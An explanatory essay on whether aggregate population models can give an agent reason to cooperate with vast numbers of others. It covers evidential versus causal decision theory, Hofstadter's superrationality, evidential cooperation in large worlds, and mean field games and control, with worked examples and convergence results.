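# Deciding whether to cooperate with vast populations: aggregate models in place of individual ones

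## The problem of cooperating with agents one cannot model

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Its best-known examples have two players, each of whom can try to work out what the other will do. An agent that faces millions of others cannot model each one, but it can use an aggregate model, which describes a population by the share of its members in each state, type or action, without tracking individuals. Economists and biologists have long used such models to predict what large populations do. It is much less clear whether an aggregate model can give an agent a reason to cooperate, especially with agents it will never meet or affect.

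A public goods game illustrates the difficulty. One million agents each decide, once and in private, whether to cooperate. Each cooperator pays a cost c and creates a benefit b, which all million agents share equally whether they cooperated or not. If x is the share of the population that cooperates, every agent receives bx, and cooperators end up with bx minus c. If b is $3 and c is $1, each agent ends up with $2 when everyone cooperates and nothing when nobody does. But an agent that cooperates pays $1 and gets back only one millionth of $3 from its own contribution, so it would be almost exactly $1 better off not cooperating, whatever the others do.

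This problem comes from the size of the group. The same contribution that returns 75 cents to the contributor in a group of four would return $1.50 in a group of two, and there would be no dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the incentive to defect in such games grows with the number of players, because the benefit is split among more people while the cost stays the same.

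### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The two-player relative of this game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used a version with these payoffs to the player who is choosing:

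| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $5 | $1 |

Defecting pays more in both columns, so two self-interested players will get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the million-agent game is also universal defection.

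Suppose now that the other player is an exact copy of the first, with the same information and surroundings. The two will reason in the same way and make the same choice, although neither can affect the other. Decision theorists disagree about what this implies.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should judge an act by what it causes. The player cannot influence the copy, so a causal decision theorist gives the copy some probability p of cooperating and uses the same p to assess both options. Cooperating is then worth 3p dollars on average and defecting 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is worth more for every p, so the player should defect. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should judge an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. An exact copy makes the same choice as the player, so the player should expect $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting,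 and should therefore cooperate. With these payoffs, an evidential decision theorist cooperates whenever the chance that the two choices match is above five in seven, so the copy need not be perfect. In a public goods game among a million exact copies, an evidential decision theorist expects $2 from cooperating and nothing from defecting, while a causal decision theorist still defects to save a dollar.

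Causal decision theorists object that cooperating with a psychological twin is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "auspicious but not efficacious". It is a sign that the twin will cooperate too, but it does not cause the twin to do so. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. People who take one box tend to leave richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

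Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a 2014 survey in which about 30 percent of philosophers favoured two boxes and 20 percent favoured one. An experiment would not help, since the two camps disagree only about what would have followed from the choice the agent did not make.

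Causal decision theory supports cooperation in some cases. An agent who learns that someone will copy it tonight has a causal reason to commit to cooperating beforehand, because the commitment will affect every copy. Oesterheld points out that this achieves nothing with agents who do not derive from the agent's own future self, such as distant strangers. An agent may also have a causal reason to cooperate if it suspects that it is itself the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explores this possibility. Outside these cases, an agent with purely selfish aims needs a non-causal theory before it can count a stranger's similarity as a reason to cooperate.

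### Superrationality and acausal coordination

In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to send him a single letter, C or D, as a move in the dilemma above against all nineteen others, without consulting them. Each would receive $57 if everybody sent C and $19 if everybody sent D. He thought that reasoning alone should lead them to C. If the problem has a rational answer, every rational player will find it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country get the same result when they divide 507 by 13. All the players will therefore send the same letter, so they should send C, which pays more when everybody sends it. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. Superrational players take into account that the others are superrational too.

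Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to his argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. Twenty friends of one columnist are weak evidence about people in general, and Hofstadter later regretted that his letter had called everyone very bright without stressing that everyone would rely on reason alone. Still, the result suggests that intelligent people can easily fail to share the reasoning his argument depends on.

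Acausal coordination is the general name for cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other, based on the correlation between their decisions. Oesterheld bases it on similarity in how agents decide, which comes in degrees, and puts less weight on perfect rationality. In acausal trade, a close relative, each agent cooperates because it expects the other to predict its behaviour. According to a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this literature began, the parties to such a trade cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement.

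Oesterheld thinks this kind of reasoning seldom matters among humans on Earth, who are comparatively few, know a good deal about one another, and can reward and punish each other. He applies it instead to the vast or infinite numbers of intelligent agents that, according to several theories in physics, exist beyond any possible contact. Space may be infinite, new universes may keep forming (as in eternal inflation), or the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics may be true. With so many agents, even a weak correlation with each could add up to a great deal. Oesterheld adds that an agent unsure whether the others exist may still have reason to act as if they do, since its decision matters more if they do, though this does not hold for every set of values. He proposes furthering the values of distant agents who reason similarly, because doing so is evidence that they do the same. This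 proposal is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

### Why one model per agent is not an option

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. The million agents of the public goods game can combine their choices in 2^1,000,000 ways, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A list of how strongly each pair of agents correlates would need about 500 billion entries. An aggregate model avoids most of this by assuming anonymity, which means that only the number of agents who do something matters, not which ones. The payoffs in the public goods game satisfy this assumption, since bx depends only on the share who cooperate. Under anonymity, the agent has 1,000,001 cases to consider, one for each possible number of cooperators.

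More computing power would not help with agents whom nobody has observed. Goals can be complex and may require complex mixtures of resources, so, as the LessWrong entry notes, an agent might be unable to conclude that any specific trading partner has a meaningful chance of existing. It may be easier to reason about kinds of agent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) does this with types, which are bundles of values, beliefs and options that many agents may share. An agent in this model needs only a probability for each type that the inhabitant of a particular universe might have, and doesn't need to know who that inhabitant is.

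Modeling another agent also creates a regress, because one agent's best choice depends on what a second will do, which depends on what the second expects of the first, and so on without end. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner, one of the twenty friends, complained to Hofstadter of "endless regresses" and defected "with a sigh of regret". The regress is also a technical problem in acausal trade. If each of two agents adopts the policy of cooperating exactly when the other does, neither can finish working out what to do. Oesterheld cites work showing that computer programs can sometimes escape the regress when they have access to each other's source code, but a million strangers have no such access.

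Superrational players do not simulate one another, because they assume that everyone is in the same position and reasons alike, which determines how their choices are correlated. This assumption is about the whole population rather than any individual, so an aggregate model seems like a natural way to extend the idea to populations whose members differ. It is uncertain whether the extension works, because Hofstadter assumed that all his players were the same and so needed no distribution of player types.

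### Three questions for an aggregate model

An agent that wants to base its choice on an aggregate model needs to know what the population will do, how its own choice bears on that, and, if the agents want different things, whose interests a compromise should serve. Hofstadter and Oesterheld both give cases in which a good answer to one of these questions doesn't help the agent answer another, though neither divides the problem in quite this way.

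Scott Buresh, another of the twenty friends, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and predicted six or seven cooperators, and there were six. He then calculated that with that many cooperators he would earn about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. Hofstadter replied that defection would have come out ahead for any number of cooperators, as long as Buresh treated his own decision as independent of the others'. Buresh had used his similarity to the other players to predict their choices, but ignored it when making his own.

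The same problem arises in the million-agent game. In one possible population, each agent decides by a private lottery with a 30 percent chance of cooperating. In another, all agents follow the same reasoning, and an observer gives that reasoning a 30 percent chance of ending in cooperation. The expected share of cooperators is 30 percent in both, but an agent's own choice is conclusive evidence about the others' choices in the second population and no evidence in the first. An agent cannot tell which population it belongs to from a model that yields only the expected share.

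A very good forecast can do harm. Oesterheld imagines a game like Hofstadter's in which a postal worker, who has learned to predict the players reliably, tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives them almost no further evidence about the others, so the evidential reason to cooperate disappears. If every player hears such a forecast, every player has the same reason to defect, and the group does worse than it would have without the forecasts. Oesterheld proposes that players commit to cooperating before they hear the forecast, or follow a decision theory under which they act as if they had.

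The question of whose interests to serve does not come up in the public goods game, because all its players want money and a contribution helps them all equally. It does come up in another of Oesterheld's examples, in which three players with strongly correlated decisions own some cake and can send each other pieces but cannot talk. The first has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. All three gain if the first ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off than no exchange, and they favour different players. Each player knows everyone's tastes and knows that the others think much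 as it does, but it cannot tell from this how much cake to send to whom. Treutlein therefore treats the choice of a compromise as a separate bargaining problem, which the agents have to solve without negotiating.

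## Mean field games: replacing many agents by a distribution

A mean field game models how a large population behaves when each member pursues its own interest. Each agent responds optimally to the population's distribution, taking it as fixed, and the agents' responses together reproduce that distribution. The name comes from physics, where a mean field approximation treats each particle as interacting with the average of the other particles instead of with each one separately.

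Economists studied games with infinitely many small players long before the term "mean field game" existed. *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Robert Aumann's nonatomic games, in which no single player has any weight. In 1973 David Schmeidler showed that games with a continuum of players have, under suitable conditions, equilibria in which nobody needs to randomise. In 2006 and 2007 the control theorists Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines and, independently, the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions gave each player a state that changes over time and is subject to chance. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) explains that their approach also avoids having to define a separate random variable for every player in a continuum, which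 is hard, because it needs only one representative player and a distribution.

### From N players to one representative agent

The construction starts from a finite game. Imagine N pedestrians crossing a square, each trying to reach the far side on time and without too much effort. A pedestrian's state is a position, and its control is the velocity it chooses at each moment. Walking through a dense part of the crowd takes more effort. In the general version that Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, sets out, player i's state X_i changes according to

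dX_i = b(X_i, α_i, μ^N) dt + σ dW_i

Here α_i is the player's control, and μ^N is the empirical distribution, the share of the N players in each state. The function b gives the direction in which the state tends to move, and the last term adds random noise, independent for each player. The player chooses α_i to minimise the expected total of a final cost g and a running cost f, which depends on the player's state and control and on the distribution.

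This setup already assumes homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that b, f, g and σ are the same for every player, though players in different states may still act differently. Anonymity here means that a player's costs and movements depend on the other players only through μ^N. Together, these assumptions make it reasonable to look for an equilibrium in which all players follow the same rule.

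As N grows, each pedestrian's effect on the crowd shrinks towards zero. The model therefore replaces the empirical distribution, which depends on what every player does, with a fixed path of distributions μ. A representative player facing μ has an ordinary one-person problem of finding the control α that minimises its expected cost J(α, μ). This control is the player's best response to μ.

Nothing so far ensures that μ is a correct description of the population. If every pedestrian expects the left side of the square to be empty and walks there, it will be full. A mean field equilibrium is therefore a pair, a control α* and a path of distributions μ*, that meets two conditions:

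- **Optimality:** J(α*, μ*) ≤ J(α, μ*) for every alternative control α.
- **Consistency:** at every time t, μ*_t is the distribution of the representative player's state when it uses α* and the population follows μ*.

In continuous time these conditions become a pair of differential equations. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation describes the player's planning and runs backward from the end of the game, while the Kolmogorov–Fokker–Planck equation describes the crowd's movement and runs forward from the start. Each contains the other's unknown, so one has to solve them together.

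### A worked example

Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, use a one-shot game, simple enough to solve by hand, about social isolation in a pandemic. Each player either stays home, for a fixed payoff h, or goes out, for a payoff of 1 − p, where p is the share of other players who go out. Suppose staying home is worth 40 cents and going out when no one else does is worth a dollar.

The best response is to go out if p is below 60 percent and to stay home if it is above. But if p were below 60 percent, everyone would go out and p would be 100 percent, and if it were above, everyone would stay home and p would be zero. The only consistent share is therefore 60 percent, where both options pay 40 cents and each player can go out with probability 0.6.

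A common way to compute an equilibrium is to alternate between finding the best response and updating the distribution. That fails here because everyone goes out when the streets are empty, then stays home when they are full, and the cycle repeats forever. Responding instead to the average of all past rounds, a method known as fictitious play, leads to 60 percent.

Now suppose there are only N players and p counts everyone who is out, including the player who is choosing. A player who goes out adds slightly to the crowding, so going out is worth a little less than in the limit. The finite game's symmetric equilibrium therefore differs from 60 percent. If all N players use 60 percent, each could gain a little by staying home for certain.

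| Players | Chance of going out in the finite game's own symmetric equilibrium | Most that one player can gain by deviating when all use 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.6% | 2.4 cents |
| 100 | 59.6% | 0.24 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 59.99996% | 0.000024 cents |

Both columns show the mean field game becoming a better guide as the population grows, but they illustrate different guarantees. Cecchin and Pelino (2017), in *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for Finite State Mean Field Games*, call them approximation and convergence. Approximation, shown in the right-hand column, means that the limit strategy is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game. Convergence, shown in the middle column, means that the finite game's equilibria approach the limit.

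### Propagation of chaos

Both guarantees depend on the population's distribution becoming predictable. In the one-shot game, this follows from the law of large numbers. If a million players each independently go out with probability 0.6, the share who go out will typically be within about 0.05 percentage points of 60 percent.

Pedestrians are less simple because they affect one another as they walk, so their positions become correlated. Propagation of chaos is the result that these correlations fade as the number of players grows. If the players start out independent and each has its own source of noise, any small group of them will remain nearly independent later. Mathematicians call this independence "chaos", and it propagates from the start of the game to later times. The result holds because any two players affect each other only through the distribution, in which each has a weight of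 1/N.

The standard proof pairs each player with an imaginary counterpart that has the same starting point and noise but responds to the limit distribution. The counterparts are independent of one another by construction, and the distance between each player and its counterpart shrinks as N grows. Physicists and mathematicians first proved such results for particles, which follow fixed laws. Laurière and colleagues note that the problem is subtler for players, who choose their behaviour in response to one another.

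The remaining error is sampling error. Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan (2018), in *From the Master Equation to Mean Field Game Limit Theory*, showed that, under strong smoothness assumptions, the actual distribution fluctuates around its limit by an amount of order 1/√N. They also allow for common noise, a shock that hits all players at once, which makes the limit distribution itself random.

### Approximation: the limit strategy in a finite game

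Suppose all N players use α*, the strategy from the mean field equilibrium. By propagation of chaos, the actual distribution is close to μ* when N is large. A single player who switches strategies hardly changes it, so that player faces almost the same distribution as in the limit, where no strategy does better than α*. If payoffs vary smoothly with the distribution, the player can gain only a little by switching. This is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone, and ε goes to zero as N grows. The argument does not require the mean field equilibrium to be unique.

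Replacing many agents by a distribution requires smoothness, which Gradwohl and Kalai measure by the most that one player's action can change another's payoff. In their isolation game with n players, this is 1/(n − 1). In a game with a sharp threshold, such as a vote that one ballot may decide, it can stay large as the population grows, so individual members can still matter.

The gain in the isolation game falls as 1/N because payoffs there are linear in the share who are out, so random fluctuations in that share cancel on average. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, list a slower general rate, of order 1/√N, for one-shot games in which payoffs change at a bounded rate. The gain can fall faster in particular games. In *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), a model of strategic behaviour around changes to a financial index,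 the possible gain falls like 1/n when players' beliefs vary at random and like 1/n² when their beliefs are fixed and closely match the assumed distribution. That guarantee covers play from a specified starting position, not what players should do after others have strayed from the equilibrium.

The approximation can be much worse in games with many steps. Yardim and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of players needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the number of steps H. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, a player may be able to gain an amount proportional to H by deviating. Rewards in their model are at most 1 per step, so this gain is a fixed fraction of the maximum total reward. A game of 20 steps may therefore need on the order of a million players, and a game of 40 steps a trillion. The bound is much better in games where small differences between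 distributions do not grow from one step to the next.

The same authors found that a mean field game is not always easier to solve than the game it replaces. Without further assumptions, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with many players. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for solving PPAD-complete problems.

Even if ε is very small, so that the limit strategy is nearly optimal, the population may not end up near the limit. A player who would lose almost nothing by deviating may well deviate. *Risk-averse mean field games* (2023) points out that, without strong assumptions, an approximate equilibrium need not resemble any exact one, even if the game has only one exact equilibrium.

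### Convergence: the finite game's own equilibria

Convergence is harder to prove because each pedestrian in a finite game could watch every other pedestrian and react to each individually. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game*, points out that one player's change of strategy can then have an outsized effect on the whole distribution, because all the others react to it. The key idea in his proof is that, on average, not too many players can be this influential at the same time.

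The problem stayed open for most of the field's first decade, according to Bayraktar and Horikawa's *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control* (2026). Markus Fischer and Lacker made the first major advances, for players whose strategies depend on the random shocks in the game but not on one another's current states. Cardaliaguet and colleagues then proved convergence for players who observe each other.

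Cardaliaguet and colleagues mainly used the master equation. In the N-player game, each player has a value function that gives its expected cost for any combination of the N players' states, and these N functions depend on one another. The master equation has only one unknown function, U(t, x, m), the expected cost from time t onward for a player in state x when the population's distribution is m. They substituted U for the true value functions in the N-player equations and showed that it almost solves them, with an error that vanishes as N grows. They call it surprising that players who can see everyone in the finite game need to know only their own state and the distribution in the limit.

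The rates depend on what one measures. Cardaliaguet and colleagues found that the gap between the true value functions and U, averaged over players, is at most C/N for some constant C. Their bound on the error in the players' actual paths is proportional to N^(−1/(d+8)), where d is the number of dimensions of the state. With one dimension, halving that bound requires 512 times as many players.

Such a slow rate may be due more to how the error is measured than to how the players behave. Cecchin and Pelino, who studied games with a finite number of states, also obtained a rate of C/N for values and a slow N^(−1/9) for paths. They note that the path rate would improve to N^(−1/2) if they measured the average error at each moment instead of the largest error over the whole game. Bayraktar and Horikawa allowed players to respond to one another's actions as well as their states, and found that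 the average squared difference between finite and limit strategies is at most C/N.

These rates rely on smoothness and on a condition that makes the equilibrium unique. The best-known such condition is Lasry and Lions's monotonicity, which roughly means that players prefer to avoid crowds. The isolation game satisfies it, but a game in which people want to do what most others do generally does not. Lacker calls uniqueness the exception in game theory. He showed that without it, the equilibria of games with finitely many players still approach equilibria of a broader kind, in which the distribution may be random, but an agent cannot tell from this result which one to expect.

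### Regret after the fact

In a mean field equilibrium, each player's choice is the best response to an expected distribution, so a player who later sees what the others did might wish to have chosen differently. Kalai's *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* showed that when there are many players, they have almost no incentive to change their actions even after learning everyone's type and action. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) builds on this result to prove that the equilibria of a large simultaneous game remain approximate equilibria even if people move one after another, see some of one another's choices, make commitments, talk beforehand or revise their decisions.

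Kalai's 2002 draft of *Large Robust Games* illustrates this with a choice between two computers, I and M. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one. A player gets 0.1 for choosing their preferred computer, plus 0.9 times the share of the other players who make the same choice. Everyone choosing their favourite is an equilibrium. With only two players, this equilibrium is fragile, because a player who prefers I but sees the other choose M would do better to choose M too.

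An I-lover regrets buying I only if fewer than about 44 percent of the other players bought it. The chance of that falls from one half with a single opponent to about 14 percent with 100 and about 0.02 percent with 1,000. Kalai showed that, in general, robustness improves exponentially as the number of players grows, much faster than the approximation rates above. Everyone buying I and everyone buying M are also robust equilibria of this game, so the theorem does not help to choose among the equilibria.

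Kalai allows players to differ in their payoffs and in their chances of being each type, as long as payoffs depend smoothly on aggregate facts about the others. But the players must know those chances, which he concedes is a strong assumption, and their types must be independent.

A variant of the isolation game shows why independence matters. Suppose an illness keeps most people at home on some days and nobody at home on others. Healthy players cannot tell which kind of day it is, so their best strategy is the one that does best on average over both kinds. Afterwards, players who stayed home on a quiet day or went out on a crowded one will regret their choice. Adding more players does not help, because the kind of day is the same for everyone.

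Independence also separates Kalai's result from Oesterheld's example of the postal worker, whose accurate forecast destroyed the players' reason to cooperate. In Kalai's model, a player's own choice carries no information about anyone else's, so it provides no evidential reason to cooperate that learning the others' choices could remove. This comparison is an extrapolation, since Kalai does not discuss evidential reasoning.

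### When nobody knows how many players there are

The results above take the number of players as given. Roger Myerson dropped this assumption in *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1998). In a Poisson game, the number of players follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, so the probability of exactly k players is e^(−n)n^k/k!. Each player's type is drawn independently from a known distribution. Since nobody knows who is playing, a strategy specifies what each type does rather than what each individual does.

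A Poisson distribution for the number of players is convenient because the numbers who choose each action are then independent of one another. If a million players are expected and each goes out with probability 0.6, the number who go out has a mean of 600,000 and the number who stay home has a mean of 400,000, but learning one number gives no information about the other. With a fixed population, either number would determine the other exactly.

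Myerson called the other property environmental equivalence. It means that a player's beliefs about the number of other players match an outsider's beliefs about the total number of players. Being in the game is evidence that the population is large, which raises the player's estimate, but the player leaves itself out of the count, which lowers it. In a Poisson game the two effects cancel exactly.

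Poisson games can also represent small numbers of people, which a distribution of shares cannot. Suppose everyone gets $3 if at least one person volunteers, and volunteering costs the volunteer $1. If the expected population is n and each player volunteers with probability q, the chance that nobody else volunteers is e^(−nq). Players are indifferent between volunteering and not when 3e^(−nq) = 1, so the expected number of volunteers, nq, is about 1.1, and there is a one in three chance that nobody volunteers. Both figures are the same whether n is a thousand or a million. A mean field model would show only that the share of volunteers falls towards zero as n grows, and would miss the difference between one volunteer and none, which is worth $3 to everyone.

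### Stable outcomes can be bad ones

Approximation results limit how much one player can gain by deviating while everyone else carries on as before. Convergence results show that the finite game's equilibria approach the limit. Neither implies that the outcome is good for the players. In the isolation game, everyone gets 40 cents in equilibrium. If only 30 percent went out, they would get 70 cents each and the others would still get 40, for an average of 49 cents. Too many people go out because each ignores the crowding they cause for others. In mean field control, a planner chooses one rule for the whole population and would take that crowding into account.

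The gap is wider in the mean field version of the prisoner's dilemma that Laurière and colleagues describe. If x is the share of the population that cooperates, a cooperator receives 3x − (1 − x), or 4x − 1, and a defector receives 4x. This is the earlier public goods game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. Universal defection is again the only equilibrium, and it gives every player 0, whereas universal cooperation would give each of them 3. If each player takes the distribution as fixed, universal defection is a very secure prediction, because a player who cooperated alone would lose 1.

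## How one agent's choice bears on the total

If a player cooperates, whether it should expect others to cooperate too depends on how its choice relates to theirs. In the public goods game, one number can describe that relation.

### The condition for cooperating

Take the game with N agents, a cost c and a shared benefit b. The decision correlation, r, is the probability that a randomly chosen other agent cooperates given that this agent does, minus the same probability given that it does not. An agent that cooperates adds one cooperator for certain. It should also expect r more cooperators for each of the N − 1 others than if it had defected. Each cooperator is worth b/N to the agent, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates when

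b[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r] > c

The first term in the brackets is causal and gives the share of the agent's own contribution that it gets back. The second is evidential and reflects what the agent's choice indicates about the others. A causal decision theorist counts only the first term, and so defects in the million-agent game, where b is $3 and c is $1. An evidential decision theorist cooperates in that game if r is above about one third.

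| Agents | Return on one's own contribution | r needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.50 | None, since cooperating pays anyway |
| 4 | $0.75 | 0.11 |
| 10 | $0.30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | $0.03 | 0.327 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.000003 | 0.333 |

The causal reason to cooperate disappears as the group grows, but the r needed for an evidential reason levels off at c/b. Beyond a hundred agents or so, group size hardly affects this threshold, and the condition is close to br > c, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology.

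Very different populations can have the same r. If a third of the others are exact copies of the agent and the rest decide independently of it, r is one third. It can also be one third if all the others loosely resemble the agent. The payoffs in this game are linear, so only the expected number of cooperators matters and the advice is the same in both cases. The agent doesn't need to know which others are its copies, or how strongly each pair of agents is correlated.

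The share of agents who will cooperate does not appear in the condition, so an agent cannot decide whether to cooperate from a forecast of that share alone.

### What the two mean field models assume about r

In a mean field game, the representative player compares the costs J(α, μ) of different strategies α while holding the distribution μ fixed. Its estimate of what the others do therefore does not depend on its own choice, so r is zero by construction. The 1/N term is also zero because the population is infinite. The left-hand side of the condition is then zero, and no benefit, however large, can make cooperation worthwhile.

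A mean field game assumes that each player chooses as if the distribution had nothing to do with its choice. This is slightly odd, because the game also treats the players as alike. Laurière and colleagues explain the consistency condition by saying that all agents are "rational in the same way" and so behave in the same way. The model uses this similarity to work out the distribution, but only after each player has chosen. Scott Buresh did much the same when he predicted his fellow players' choices from his own inclinations and then defected.

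Mean field control drops the assumption that μ is fixed. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) compares the two problems. In the control problem, a planner minimises J(α, μ^α), where μ^α is the distribution that results when everyone uses α. If the representative player changes its rule, everyone else changes theirs too. The planner therefore solves an ordinary optimisation problem instead of searching for an equilibrium. In the public goods game, a rule of cooperating with probability a gives each agent 3a − a = 2a dollars, so the best rule is to always cooperate.

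An evidential decision theorist surrounded by exact copies makes the same calculation, so mean field control corresponds to r = 1. Carmona and his co-authors write about planners and incentives, not decision theory, so this correspondence is inferred from their definitions.

The correspondence holds for rules but not always for single acts. In the isolation game, the best common rule is to go out with probability 0.3, which earns an average of 49 cents. If all the copies had to take the same action, they would do best to stay home and earn 40 cents, because they would earn nothing by all going out. To average 49 cents, they must share a rule but randomise separately. An agent reasoning about its copies therefore needs to know whether they share its final action or only the rule that produces it. In the public goods game this makes no difference, because the best rule involves no randomness.

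### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a population loses when its members optimise separately. It is the cost per player in the worst equilibrium, divided by the cost per player under the best common rule. It can't be below 1, since a planner could always prescribe the equilibrium strategy. Computer scientists introduced it for routing games, in which drivers choose their own routes through a network. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) extended it to games with infinitely many players and computed it for a family of exactly solvable games.

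In one version, each player starts at position 1 and has a cost that rises with its distance from zero, its distance from half the average position, and its effort. Positions are subject to noise and tend to drift away from zero, faster when the average is further from zero. A player's effort to return towards zero therefore also slows everyone else's drift, but no player in the game takes that benefit into account. With the default values in the paper, the formulas give a cost per player of 3.44 in equilibrium and 3.35 under the planner's rule, so the price of anarchy is only 1.03. If the average's pull is ten times as strong, the costs are 34.6 and 12.3, and the price of anarchy is 2.8. The three authors proved that this ratio grows without limit as the pull increases.

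The price of anarchy can also be exactly 1. This happens when the players start at zero on average, because the average then stays at zero and one player's effort does nothing for the others. The price of anarchy also approaches 1 as the penalty on effort becomes very large, because a planner would then ask for almost no effort. The gain from moving a population from r = 0 to r = 1 therefore depends on how strongly its members affect one another, and in some games it is zero.

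### Partway between game and control

Most real populations presumably have an r somewhere between 0 and 1. In their 2023 paper, Carmona and colleagues define a family of games that lie between the two extremes, although they had a different purpose in mind. In a λ-interpolated game, each player minimises

(1 − λ)J(α, μ) + λJ(α, μ^α)

for some λ between 0 and 1. As in a mean field game, the player treats μ as fixed, and the consistency condition has to hold in equilibrium. Setting λ to 0 gives the mean field game, and setting it to 1 gives mean field control.

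The purpose was to find incentives that lead selfish players to a better outcome. The equilibrium equations are the same as those of an ordinary mean field game in which each player also pays λ times the effect of its behaviour on everyone else's costs. When λ is 1 and the equations have only one solution, selfish players behave exactly as a planner would want. The paper describes an "invisible hand" that raises λ gradually and lets the players settle into a new equilibrium after each step. If the players prefer to avoid crowds, in the sense of Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition, the average cost never rises as λ increases.

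The isolation game illustrates this, although the paper's theorems are about games in continuous time. Going out imposes a cost on everyone else who is out, so the charge for going out is λ times the share of people who are out. In equilibrium, that share is 60 percent divided by 1 + λ. Not counting the charge, players average 40 cents when λ is 0, 48 cents when it is one half, and 49 cents when it is 1, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the first half of the range.

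In the public goods game the change is abrupt. If a player cooperates with probability a and the population's share of cooperators is x, the player's interpolated payoff is

3[(1 − λ)x + λa] − a

Since the player takes x as fixed, raising a increases the player's payoff exactly when 3λ is greater than 1. Everyone therefore defects if λ is below one third and cooperates if it is above. For general payoffs, the condition for cooperating is λb > c, which is the evidential condition for a large population with λ in place of r. Carmona and colleagues do not draw this parallel; it comes from comparing the two formulas.

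The parallel breaks down when payoffs are not linear. Suppose that contributions reinforce one another, so that each agent receives 3x² dollars instead of 3x, and that r is 0.4. This could be true in two ways:

- There is a 40 percent chance that everyone's choice matches the agent's, and a 60 percent chance that all the others defect whatever it does. Cooperating then brings an expected benefit of 0.4 × $3, or $1.20, which is worth the $1 cost.
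- Exactly 40 percent of the population is certain to match the agent's choice, and the other 60 percent is certain to defect. Cooperating then brings a benefit of $3 × 0.4², or 48 cents, which is not worth the cost.

A λ-interpolated game with λ = 0.4 agrees with the first case if everyone else is defecting. It averages the payoffs from two distributions, whereas the second case requires the payoff from one mixed distribution. In this respect, λ behaves like the probability that the whole population moves with the agent rather than the share of the population that does. An agent with nonlinear payoffs therefore needs to know both r and how widely the possible totals are spread, which is affected by correlation.

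λ also differs from r in being part of the players' payoffs, so a government could in principle set it with a tax or a subsidy. A selfish causal decision theorist who received a subsidy of more than $1 for each contribution would cooperate without considering correlation. Altruism would have a similar effect. An agent that valued each other person's gain at λ times its own would face the same condition as the evidential decision theorist, with λ in place of r, even in a group of four. By contrast, r describes what an agent believes about others, and neither a tax nor greater altruism would make a stranger's decision resemble the agent's own.

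λ-interpolated games also don't explain how separate individuals could come to act together. For a finite population, Carmona and colleagues imagine N groups of N players each. Each group chooses a common rule, and its members' costs depend partly on the distribution within the group and partly on that of the whole population. They conjecture, without a full proof, that the interpolated equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium among these groups. This model assumes that each group already acts as a unit, which an agent facing a million strangers would have to establish.

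### The temptation to deviate

Even if a population reaches the social optimum, each member could usually do better by abandoning it. Carmona and colleagues call this potential gain the price of instability. It is a player's cost from following the planner's rule minus its cost from doing whatever is best for itself while everyone else keeps following the rule. In the public goods game it is $1. In the isolation game it is 21 cents, because a player who always goes out gets 70 cents when the others go out only 30 percent of the time.

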